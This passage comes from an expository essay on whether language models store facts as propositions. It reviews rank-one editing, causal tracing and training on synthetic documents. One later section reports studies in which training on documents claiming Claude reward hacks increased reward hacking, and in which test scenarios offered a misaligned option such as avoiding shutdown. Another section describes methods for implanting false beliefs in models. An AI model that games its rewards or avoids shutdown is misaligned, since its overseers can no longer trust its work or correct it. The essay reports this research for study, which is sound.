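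2. The current output is Wk\* = (2, 0) and the desired one is v\* = (0, 2). The difference is (−2, 2), so Λ = (−1.6, 1.6).
3. The change is [−0.4 −1.6; 0.4 1.6], so Ŵ = [0.6 −0.6; 0.4 1.6].

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after | City after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | Seattle |
| Smith Tower | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1.6) | Paris |

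The edit changes the stored location of the Space Needle and leaves the market in Seattle, but it also changes the location of Smith Tower, whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's and is rare in the sample. Without C⁻¹, the edit would have affected both directions equally and changed the market's location as well. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so they can overlap much less.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The table gives the percentage of cases, across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, in which the model assigned a higher probability to the desired answer than to the competing one.

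| Desired answer | Before editing | Rank-one edit | Ordinary finetuning of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 24.7 | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| Old answer for similar subjects | 78.1 | 75.4 | 40.4 |

Finetuning also taught the model the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for other subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edit also affected related claims about Curie. The edited model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics.

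However, a rank-one edit changes something closer to a one-way association from a subject to something about it than to a proposition. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before, and changing that takes a second edit. Both wordings express the same proposition, so the stored-fact program would need only one line for them.

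### What a successful edit says about location

Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where the effects measured by tracing had also been largest. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where facts are stored, but they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

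Researchers measured the tracing effect at several layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and tried a rank-one edit at each layer. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If an edit works by replacing the stored record, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but they could still be changed by editing layers 4–9.

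Average scores exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, leaving more for tracing to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

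An edit to the stored-fact program can work even if it isn't made where the original fact is stored. Suppose a programmer inserts color(grass,brown) above all the other lines about colour. The program now prints "It's brown." for grass, although the lines that used to produce "green" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-J. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject accumulates over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

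They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and cite evidence that swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, citing evidence that the order of layers hardly matters.

The results of Hase and colleagues undermine the inference from a successful edit to where the model had stored the original fact. This matters for clause (b), because a successful edit proves only that the altered weights can produce an answer, and the original answer may have come from elsewhere. Erasing a fact has the same weakness, because a change in one layer can suppress an answer that other layers still supply. The results do not refute causal tracing as a method for studying activations, since restoring the activations at the end of a subject's name does bring the answer back,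 whatever happens when someone edits the weights.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied rank-one editing to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The paper cites the dispute as a reason to measure how well edits work at each of several matrices rather than rely on tracing to choose one.

### How widely a fact is spread

A fact may have no single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's name for the model to recall a fact about it. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only certain layers process the name and gave the layers between them activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", the excluded layers weren't needed. In their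 illustration, the model still answers "German" when processing of the name skips straight to layer 4 and from there to layer 8, but it answers "English" when processing skips straight to layer 5.

In both models studied, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network. When the other sets are excluded, the model needs every layer in the remaining set, but it can do without that whole set by using another.

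Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed and redundant way. They propose that an edit succeeds by changing a step the computation needs, which may not be where the fact is stored. This would explain Hase's results. But by their own account, a necessary layer may only convert the name into a form another layer can use, so processing could be spread over several layers even if the fact were stored in one.

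Other evidence suggests more compact storage. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports candidates for "entity cells", single units in the early layers that respond to one person or place, in seven models from five families. Some respond even when the name is misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another language. The causal evidence was clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other six models. But a cell for Barack Obama would represent him, not any proposition about him, so facts about him could still be spread widely across the network.

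The same fact may also depend on different weights in different tasks. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, during the training of OLMo-3-7B and tested each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats used one stored record, a model that could recall a fact in one format should also recall it in every other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the model could not do so by the expected point in training. The figure for a model with 32 billion weights was 50.3%.

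In a second experiment, on other models, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of components needed only for one fact in one format. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, disabling such a set reduced accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. This is weaker evidence against a shared record than the first experiment, because the search penalised components also needed for other formats. A model could have both a shared record and extra components for each format.

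The formats do seem to share some information. Facts that the model could produce in its own words generally became available in the other formats too, though the reverse was less common. Disabling a format's own components reduced accuracy, but the model recovered most of the loss when it reasoned in writing before answering. With written reasoning, disabling the components for other formats did more harm than it did when the model answered directly. Written reasoning apparently lets a model use a record tied to one format when answering in another.

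### Whether edits reach the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests of generality for thousands of edits, with several kinds of question about each. The table illustrates these questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The scores are for rank-one edits to GPT-2.

| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy (%) |
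|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5 |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9 |
| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 |
| Leaving other facts about the subject alone | Prince's mother | 37.6 |

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge beforehand. The last row therefore shows that most of the facts about the subject that should have survived the edit did not. When another test used a different name for the same subject, such as Prince's full name, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Averaged over all the tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts.

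When rank-one edits to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA failed, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it declined to name anyone or anything, and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or irrelevant text. So the edits had broad effects, but rarely the ones the new proposition implied.

The models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when the prompt stated it. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This beat rank-one editing by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. Much of the problem therefore lies in how the edit stores the fact rather than in the model's ability to reason from it.

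An edit's failure to generalize is evidence against the original fact being a general ingredient, in Smith's sense, only if the edit changed the original record. Hase's results give reason to doubt that it did. When a programmer inserts color(grass,brown) into the stored-fact program, the general fact about vegetation stays unchanged, so the program still prints "It's green." for vegetation, hedges and moss. Someone who saw only these answers might wrongly conclude that the program had no general fact about vegetation.

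A transformer's structure explains some of the failures. A Prolog search can return to any line at any time, but a transformer's computation at each token passes through each layer only once. Suppose researchers change the capital of Texas in layer 6, but the model identifies Dallas as being in Texas only in layer 10. By then it is too late to use the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this problem "hopping too late" and addresses it by writing the new fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. Most of the two-step answers were therefore still wrong, but the improvement fits the evidence that models store facts redundantly.

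Researchers have also begun to edit diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out text instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the tests of Cohen and colleagues to two such models, LLaDA and Dream. For facts that both versions of the editing procedure changed successfully, accuracy on logical consequences was 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream. These figures come from only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, so they show little more than that the difficulty also occurs outside ordinary transformers.

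### When a passage contradicts a stored fact

Researchers can also test a stored fact without changing the weights, by putting a passage that contradicts it in the prompt. The prompt and the weights then support different answers. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, gave three models nearly 5,900 passages that assert falsehoods, for example that the BBC develops macOS. After each passage, they asked a question that the falsehood answers.

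| Model | Followed the passage | Resisted it | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 46% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Even without the passage, the model could not answer some of these questions, or answered them with the falsehood. Excluding those questions, 41% of Llama's answers followed the passage, compared with 53% of Mistral's and 41% of Gemma's. So the passage failed to displace the model's stored answer in about half of the cases where the two conflicted. A different set of scoring rules changed these figures by up to three points.

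When models had no competing belief about the information in a passage, they accepted it nearly every time. Mistral rejected one such passage, about "Windows 13", because it treated the product as nonexistent. The contrast with the earlier results suggests that a stored fact, rather than general inattention to the prompt, causes the resistance. It doesn't show where the fact is stored or whether it has a single record.

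A passage can influence a model's response even when the model resists it. Llama answered that Adobe develops Illustrator, but added that the BBC had been involved in creating it. In another response, a model said that Apple develops the standard iPad, but made up a luxury "Bentley iPad" that would make the passage partly true. In both responses, the stored fact still determined the answer to the question.

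The outcome also depends on the user's instructions. Ho and colleagues tried ten plain instructions on the passages each model had not followed, such as telling it to answer from the context even if the context is false. With the most effective wording, Llama followed 96% of these passages, Mistral 69% and Gemma 99%. With the least effective, the figures were 55%, 40% and 66%. The rate at which a stored fact overrides a passage therefore reflects both how firmly the model holds the fact and whether it treats the question as one about the world or about the document.

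A model can return to a stored fact later in a conversation. Ho and colleagues also used optimised strings of text that made the models accept nearly all the passages they had resisted. When the researchers then repeated the question without the passage, Llama repeated the false answer in only 17% of cases and Gemma in 32%, though Mistral did so in 88%. Llama sometimes corrected itself without being challenged. When a plain instruction had produced the false answer, Llama kept it more often (81%), as did Gemma (52%), so persistence depends on how the researchers obtained the first answer as well as on the stored fact.

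Questions about consequences come closest to Smith's test. After the passage about macOS, the researchers asked when the company that developed it was founded and which country it is based in, without naming Apple or the BBC. Even with the most effective instruction, Gemma answered 1976 and the United States, which are right for Apple. On such questions, the best instruction produced answers consistent with the passage in 55% of cases for Llama, 46% for Mistral and 44% for Gemma. The questions were all based on false passages that the models had resisted at first, so the rates might be higher for a correct update to an outdated belief. In the macOS case, the stored association with Apple guided answers about a date and a country, although the prompt contradicted it and never mentioned Apple.

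## Behaviour changed by statements in the training text

Rank-one editing puts a fact into weights that researchers have chosen. Models normally acquire facts by training on text, so researchers can test more directly whether a stored statement guides behaviour by training a model on the statement. They then measure its behaviour in a task that the training text never demonstrated. For example, a model might be trained on the statement that a certain chatbot answers in German. If it then replies in German when a prompt addresses it as that chatbot, the statement has changed its behaviour as well as given it a sentence to repeat. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses a fact that is not in its context, the text of the prompt.

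### Chatbots that the model has only read about

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote a description of each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on the descriptions, without any examples of these chatbots' answers. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question, such as what the weather was like, without describing the chatbot's behaviour. The model had to answer immediately, without first writing any reasoning that might restate the description.

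The first attempt, which trained the model on 300 copies of each description, failed. The model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. After this change, the model behaved as described in 17% of cases.

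In some runs, the researchers added descriptions of three more chatbots, with examples of their answers, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These examples didn't raise accuracy above the baseline unless the training text also stated the fact in many wordings. Such paraphrases raised accuracy above the baseline even without the examples.

An average of 17% is still low, since a model that always answered correctly as Pangolin and failed at the other six tasks would score 14%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new prompts but improved much less at acting on them. A model can therefore state a proposition that has little effect on what it does, which is why Smith's dinosaur example doesn't rely on recitation.

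A harder version of the test required models to use two facts. The prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant". According to one set of documents, the company Latent makes Pangolin, and according to another, Pangolin answers in German. The best model, LLaMA with 13 billion weights, scored 9%. With one wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. This is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts, because the documents about German shared no keywords with the prompt.

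The clearest controlled comparison used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's outputs and strengthens whatever earned a high score. Berglund and colleagues finetuned two copies of a smaller LLaMA model on the same material, except that one copy never saw the descriptions of Pangolin. Both then wrote film reviews in response to an English prompt that mentioned Pangolin, and earned this reward:

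R = sentiment + 10 × German

Here, sentiment measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and German is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that wasn't trained on text about Pangolin never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the other copy wrote in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The copies differed only in those descriptions, so the statement about Pangolin must have led the model to the bonus.

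After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The statement had helped the model learn to answer in German but no longer determined when it did so. This resembles Dreyfus's account of experts, who may need explicit facts while learning a skill and stop using them afterwards.

### Statements that conflict with examples

Nothing else in the training text described how Pangolin behaves. Usually, though, the training text also contains examples that conflict with a statement. A model asked for a London weather report for 2050 could copy the temperatures in the many reports from 2023 or account for the warming that scientific papers predict. Meinke and Evans (2023) built small versions of this conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*.

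In the first, they finetuned a chat model, Llama-2 7B Chat, on examples in which an assistant refuses to advise on problems with body parts but helps with problems with objects. They left four body parts and four objects out of the examples. The training text also included statements, each in 200 phrasings, that chatbots should answer questions about two of the missing body parts and refuse questions about two of the missing objects. The statements about the other four missing items agreed with the examples.

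To measure the effect of the statements, they compared this model with one trained only on the examples:

effect = s × [ln(p₊ / p₋) − ln(q₊ / q₋)]

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model trained on the statements will help or refuse, respectively, and q₊ and q₋ are the same probabilities for the other model. The sign s is +1 if the statement recommends helping and −1 if it recommends refusing, so a positive effect is always a shift towards what the statement recommends. The effect is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

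The average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% margin of error of 0.36. Meinke and Evans translate this as a rise from a 1% to a 3% chance of helping, but their own formula gives a rise to 1.8%. The effect was detectable, but with either figure the model would still refuse nearly every time, so a user would see little difference.

The second task was to write profiles of teachers from various countries. In half of the runs, 80% of the European teachers in the examples were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The genders were swapped in the other half. The statements were about countries missing from the examples (for instance, that nearly all teachers in Italy are women). The table gives the effect of the statements, in nats, for models of different sizes (B means billion weights).

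| Version of the test | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital, not the country | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statements name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
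| Profiles give the teacher's name before the gender | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – |

If the examples alone would give a 20% chance of a female teacher, an effect of 0.52 nats raises it to 30%, and an effect of 1.46 nats raises it to 52%. A model that simply believed the statement should give about 90%, which would require an effect of 3.6 nats. The statements therefore influenced the models, but usually less than the examples did.

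The lower rows report tests of whether the models were only matching words. A model that often sees "Italy" near "female" might produce "Female" after "Italy" without having learned anything about teachers. Meinke and Evans had guarded against this by writing about half the statements in negative form, such as that Italy has almost no male teachers. They then removed the shared words. In one version, the statements mentioned only large cities and the prompt named the country. In another, the statements used "men" and "women", while the profiles used "Male" and "Female". The effects shrank, but all stayed positive and nearly all were statistically significant.

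These checks rule out repeated words as the explanation. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model could associate Rome with Italy, and "women" with "female", without combining propositions. Meinke and Evans claim only "rudimentary reasoning abilities".

The third task was to write weather reports for November and December after examples from January to October, in which the chance of rain steadily rose or fell. Statements about the two missing months had an effect of 0.34 nats. But when rain depended on whether the year was odd or even, statements about particular years had no measurable effect (−0.01, with a margin of 0.22). This result comes from only four runs, and Meinke and Evans call it surprising.

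Model size mattered less than they had expected. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many weights as the smallest, but its effect in the original test was less than twice as large. Adding accurate statements about the countries in the examples, so that the model could learn to trust such statements, raised the smallest model's effect to 0.61 nats and the largest model's to 0.64. Berglund and colleagues had found a clearer improvement with size, but their test required the model to perform a task, such as supplying a calling code. Small models were worse at these tasks even with the instructions in the prompt, so part of the trend in accuracy reflects general ability rather than greater use of remembered statements.

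### Retrieving a fact or absorbing its consequences

Meinke and Evans offer two explanations of how a statement in the training text affects later answers. The model may store the statement, retrieve it when a prompt makes it relevant, and use it to work out an answer. Or the model may derive the statement's consequences during training, so that it can answer later without retrieving it.

The two Prolog programs differ in the same way after a drought. Each time someone asks, the stored-fact program derives that grass is brown, whereas the print-rule program's programmer worked this out beforehand.

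Only retrieval fits Smith's picture closely, because it requires the stored proposition to help produce the answer. If training has built the statement's consequences into the weights, the statement explains why the weights are as they are, much like Dretske's structuring causes, but the model can answer without using any representation of the statement. The model may also have stored the statement and be able to recite it, even though its behaviour depends on something else.

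Suppose a model has learned that Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and it now replies in German when addressed as Latent's assistant. The following tests would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Test after training | Expected result if the model retrieves the fact | Expected result if training absorbed the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stored fact so that Pangolin answers in French | Latent's assistant replies in French | Latent's assistant still replies in German |
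| Swap "German" for "French" in the activations that represent Pangolin's language | The reply is in French | The reply is still in German |
| Ask which translator a company using Pangolin should hire | A German translator | A German translator only if training also absorbed this consequence |

For the top two tests, researchers would first have to find the stored fact or its representation, and check that changing it affected nothing else. The translator question is easier to ask but less conclusive, because a model might retrieve the fact to answer that question and still rely on a habit learned in training when it chooses a language. Training could also complete only part of the inference, by associating Latent closely with Pangolin, so that the model takes the last step when it answers.

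The existing evidence is mixed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on many pieces of partial information about an unnamed thing, none of which identified it alone. The models could still learn what it was and use that knowledge in other tasks. A model could hardly retrieve all the pieces for each answer, so training had probably combined them.

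However, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that a model can deduce something from a statement in its training text only if the prompt shares a keyword with that statement, or with the first statement in a chain. This is to be expected if the prompt has to trigger retrieval. If training routinely worked out the consequences of statements, questions about Latent's assistant should also have been about as easy as questions about Pangolin. The poor results on questions that need two facts suggest that training doesn't do this reliably. They don't prove retrieval, because a model that retrieves facts can also fail to combine them, for example when it finds the first fact too late in its layers to look up the second.

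### Documents about the behaviour of AI systems

Later studies used statements about AI systems themselves, partly because models' training text contains many stories and papers about AI misbehaving. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such text could affect reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated two sets of documents about the company's model, Claude. In one, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Neither set contains demonstrations of reward hacking, and related keywords are about equally common in both.

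The researchers trained several models on each set, an early use of what researchers later called synthetic document finetuning. They then gave the models office-like tasks that tempted them to cheat, for example by writing an overly favourable product review, and let them reason in writing first. The table gives the percentage of responses for the two most capable models, the largest in an internal series (XL) and a version of Claude Haiku.

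| Model and measure | No documents | Documents in which Claude often reward hacks | Documents in which Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL: written reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku: written reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Since the two sets of documents used similar vocabulary, their opposite effects on reward hacking probably came from their claims. The increase in written reasoning also suggests that some models, when deciding what to do, brought up what they had learned. There were exceptions, such as the second-largest model in the series, where documents in which Claude often hacks its rewards didn't increase hacking. The researchers don't know why.

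OpenAI has used an even stricter control. Researchers trained one copy of a model on documents claiming that the software grading its code rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, while European Union law requires for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse, then measured the difference in how often the two copies used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 70% of cases and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points towards the style the grader was said to reward. An existing preference for list comprehensions would raise both figures and largely cancel out.

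The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, and found that later versions sided with the grader more. The effect of the stated fact therefore depended on the model's inclinations from earlier training. Similarly, in McCarthy's advice taker, a fact about cars led to action only when combined with a formula for what the user wanted. The result doesn't show how the model uses the fact, because the model was trained on the documents after reinforcement learning. If it was already inclined to seek reward, it might have learned what the documents implied for its behaviour while training on them.

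Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems face a risky choice and behave either well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning that the AI would act against what people want from it, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

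| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The right-hand column is better evidence of generality, because the researchers had generated no documents for those questions. Documents about good behaviour had a large effect on them, and documents about bad behaviour had none. The difference also persisted after the models had the same further training on conversations and preferred answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

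However, these questions are fairly close to the statements, and the researchers describe them as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. Someone who has read many stories about honest AI systems would predict honesty, whether or not she was honest herself. To show that the documents changed the model's own behaviour, researchers need to give it tasks in which it has to act.

Korbak and colleagues ran such tasks for OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They started with a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant, they trained one copy on Tice's documents about good behaviour and another on those about bad behaviour. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three copies to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without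 any safety training.

On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In one of the two exceptions, the copy that had read about bad AI behaved better than the one that had read about good AI, contrary to expectation. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

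### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict between Tice's results and OpenAI's comes from the kind of evaluation each used. OpenAI's three copies had the same size and later training, yet they differed clearly on questions resembling the documents and less so in conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI would have confirmed the effect if it had asked only Tice's questions, and Tice and colleagues might have found a much smaller effect if they had measured only agent tasks.

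The amount of text may also matter. The two OpenAI copies trained on invented documents each received about 340 million tokens of them, compared with about 5.5 billion for each of the two models that Tice and colleagues trained on such documents. OpenAI lists this as a possible reason for its results. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because in Hu's study most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. Those documents made general claims about Claude and reward hacking, the behaviour the tests measured, while Tice's documents are mostly about particular choices by a variety of AI systems.

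Timing seems less important. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that material learned late may be more prominent in a model's memory, but also cites evidence that late documents are somewhat less effective. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by introducing documents only in the last 10% of training. OpenAI introduced its documents at roughly the same stage.

The effect of size is harder to isolate because no study compared models of different sizes on all the relevant evaluations. OpenAI's copies made far fewer misaligned choices than Tice's, which left less room for the documents to improve them. The documents about good behaviour and those about bad behaviour may also have worked in the same way, by drawing the model's attention to misconduct regardless of what they said about it. OpenAI considers this explanation, which, if correct, would weaken the case that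 a belief that AI systems behave well caused the improvement.

Later training can also override what a model has read. In Hu and colleagues' study, ordinary training on conversations or on helpful and harmless answers removed nearly all the increase in deception and tampering with software tests. Smaller increases in flattery and exaggeration sometimes survived. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with effects persisting through reinforcement learning in some studies but weakening in others when the model has to resist pressure.

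### Statements that affect later training

A statement can also leave a model's current behaviour unchanged but affect what it learns next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the specification they were supposed to follow, then finetuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical finetuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The examples were open to more than one interpretation, and the documents influenced which one the model generalized from.

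Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) isolate this delayed effect in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters, who each had two unrelated traits. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Neither of the two models they tested showed the second trait after training on the documents. They then finetuned the models on examples of the first trait alone, such as rubber-duck explanations. After this, the second trait appeared in 23–93% of responses to questions designed to reveal it, depending on the model and the character. The same finetuning never produced the second trait in models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

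The effect was specific to the trait described in the documents. For example, teaching a model to explain science like a schoolteacher didn't make it discourage friendships. Across six such alternatives, the second trait appeared in 0–10% of responses, compared with at least 49% when the same model was taught the trait described in the documents. For one character, who likes owls and acacia trees, the brief for the documents included the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, so in this case the model may have been following another statement it had read.

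Models could also link traits that appeared in separate documents. The researchers added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Finetuning on rubber-duck explanations then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both traits. For the other characters, the rates were 71% and 100%. These rates are much higher than the 9% that Berglund's best model scored on two facts, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Hahm's models had already learned one of the traits from 1,000 examples, and each of Hahm's figures comes from only ten questions, asked ten times each.

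These results bear on retrieval because Hahm and colleagues also produced the second trait without finetuning on the first, by prompting the model to behave in the first way. The second trait then appeared in 45–56% of responses, but never in models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A prompt changes no weights, so the model must already have learned the link between the traits from the documents, and the prompt activated it. The documents had not simply given the model a general habit of discouraging friendships.

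One would expect that if the model recognised Ducky from the style and retrieved what it had read about Ducky. But the model could also have learned a direct association between the two styles, without using a proposition about the character. Adding the activation direction for the first trait also brought out the second trait, even after the researchers removed the part of that direction that pointed towards the second. This makes it less likely that overlap between the two directions explains the result, but a learned association could still produce it through later layers. A better test of retrieval would be to change the stored fact about Ducky's attitude to friendship and check whether the model's advice changed to match.

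How far a statement's influence extends also seems to depend on what the model already associates with its subject. Ducky and Pangolin were new to the models, whereas every model's training text includes a great deal about AI. Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that documents predictably steered the results of later training when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an existing one, such as that between reward hacking and wider misconduct. Tice's documents competed with existing associations about AI, just as the statements about Italian teachers competed with examples from the rest of Europe.

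## How deeply implanted beliefs reach

A model might act on a statement from its training text in one task and ignore or reject it in another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. Belief depth has three components, which bear on different parts of Smith's hypothesis.

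| Measure | What it tests | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it | The causal claim in clause (b) |
| Robustness | Whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it | Whether the model treats the proposition as true, as knowledge requires, or merely supposes it |
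| Internal resemblance | Whether the model's activations for the fact look like those for true statements | The reading claim in clause (a) |

Even if a model passes all three measures, its behaviour may not depend on the representation the probe detects. None of the measures tests whether that representation is essential to the behaviour.

### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and implanted one false fact at a time. For each fact, they prepared several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. These details settle questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

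The 24 facts fall into four classes, according to how badly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | None, because the model's training data ends earlier |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts reports in the training data, but is easy to imagine |
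| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The researchers compared three methods of implanting these facts. For prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they split each description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to rank-one editing.

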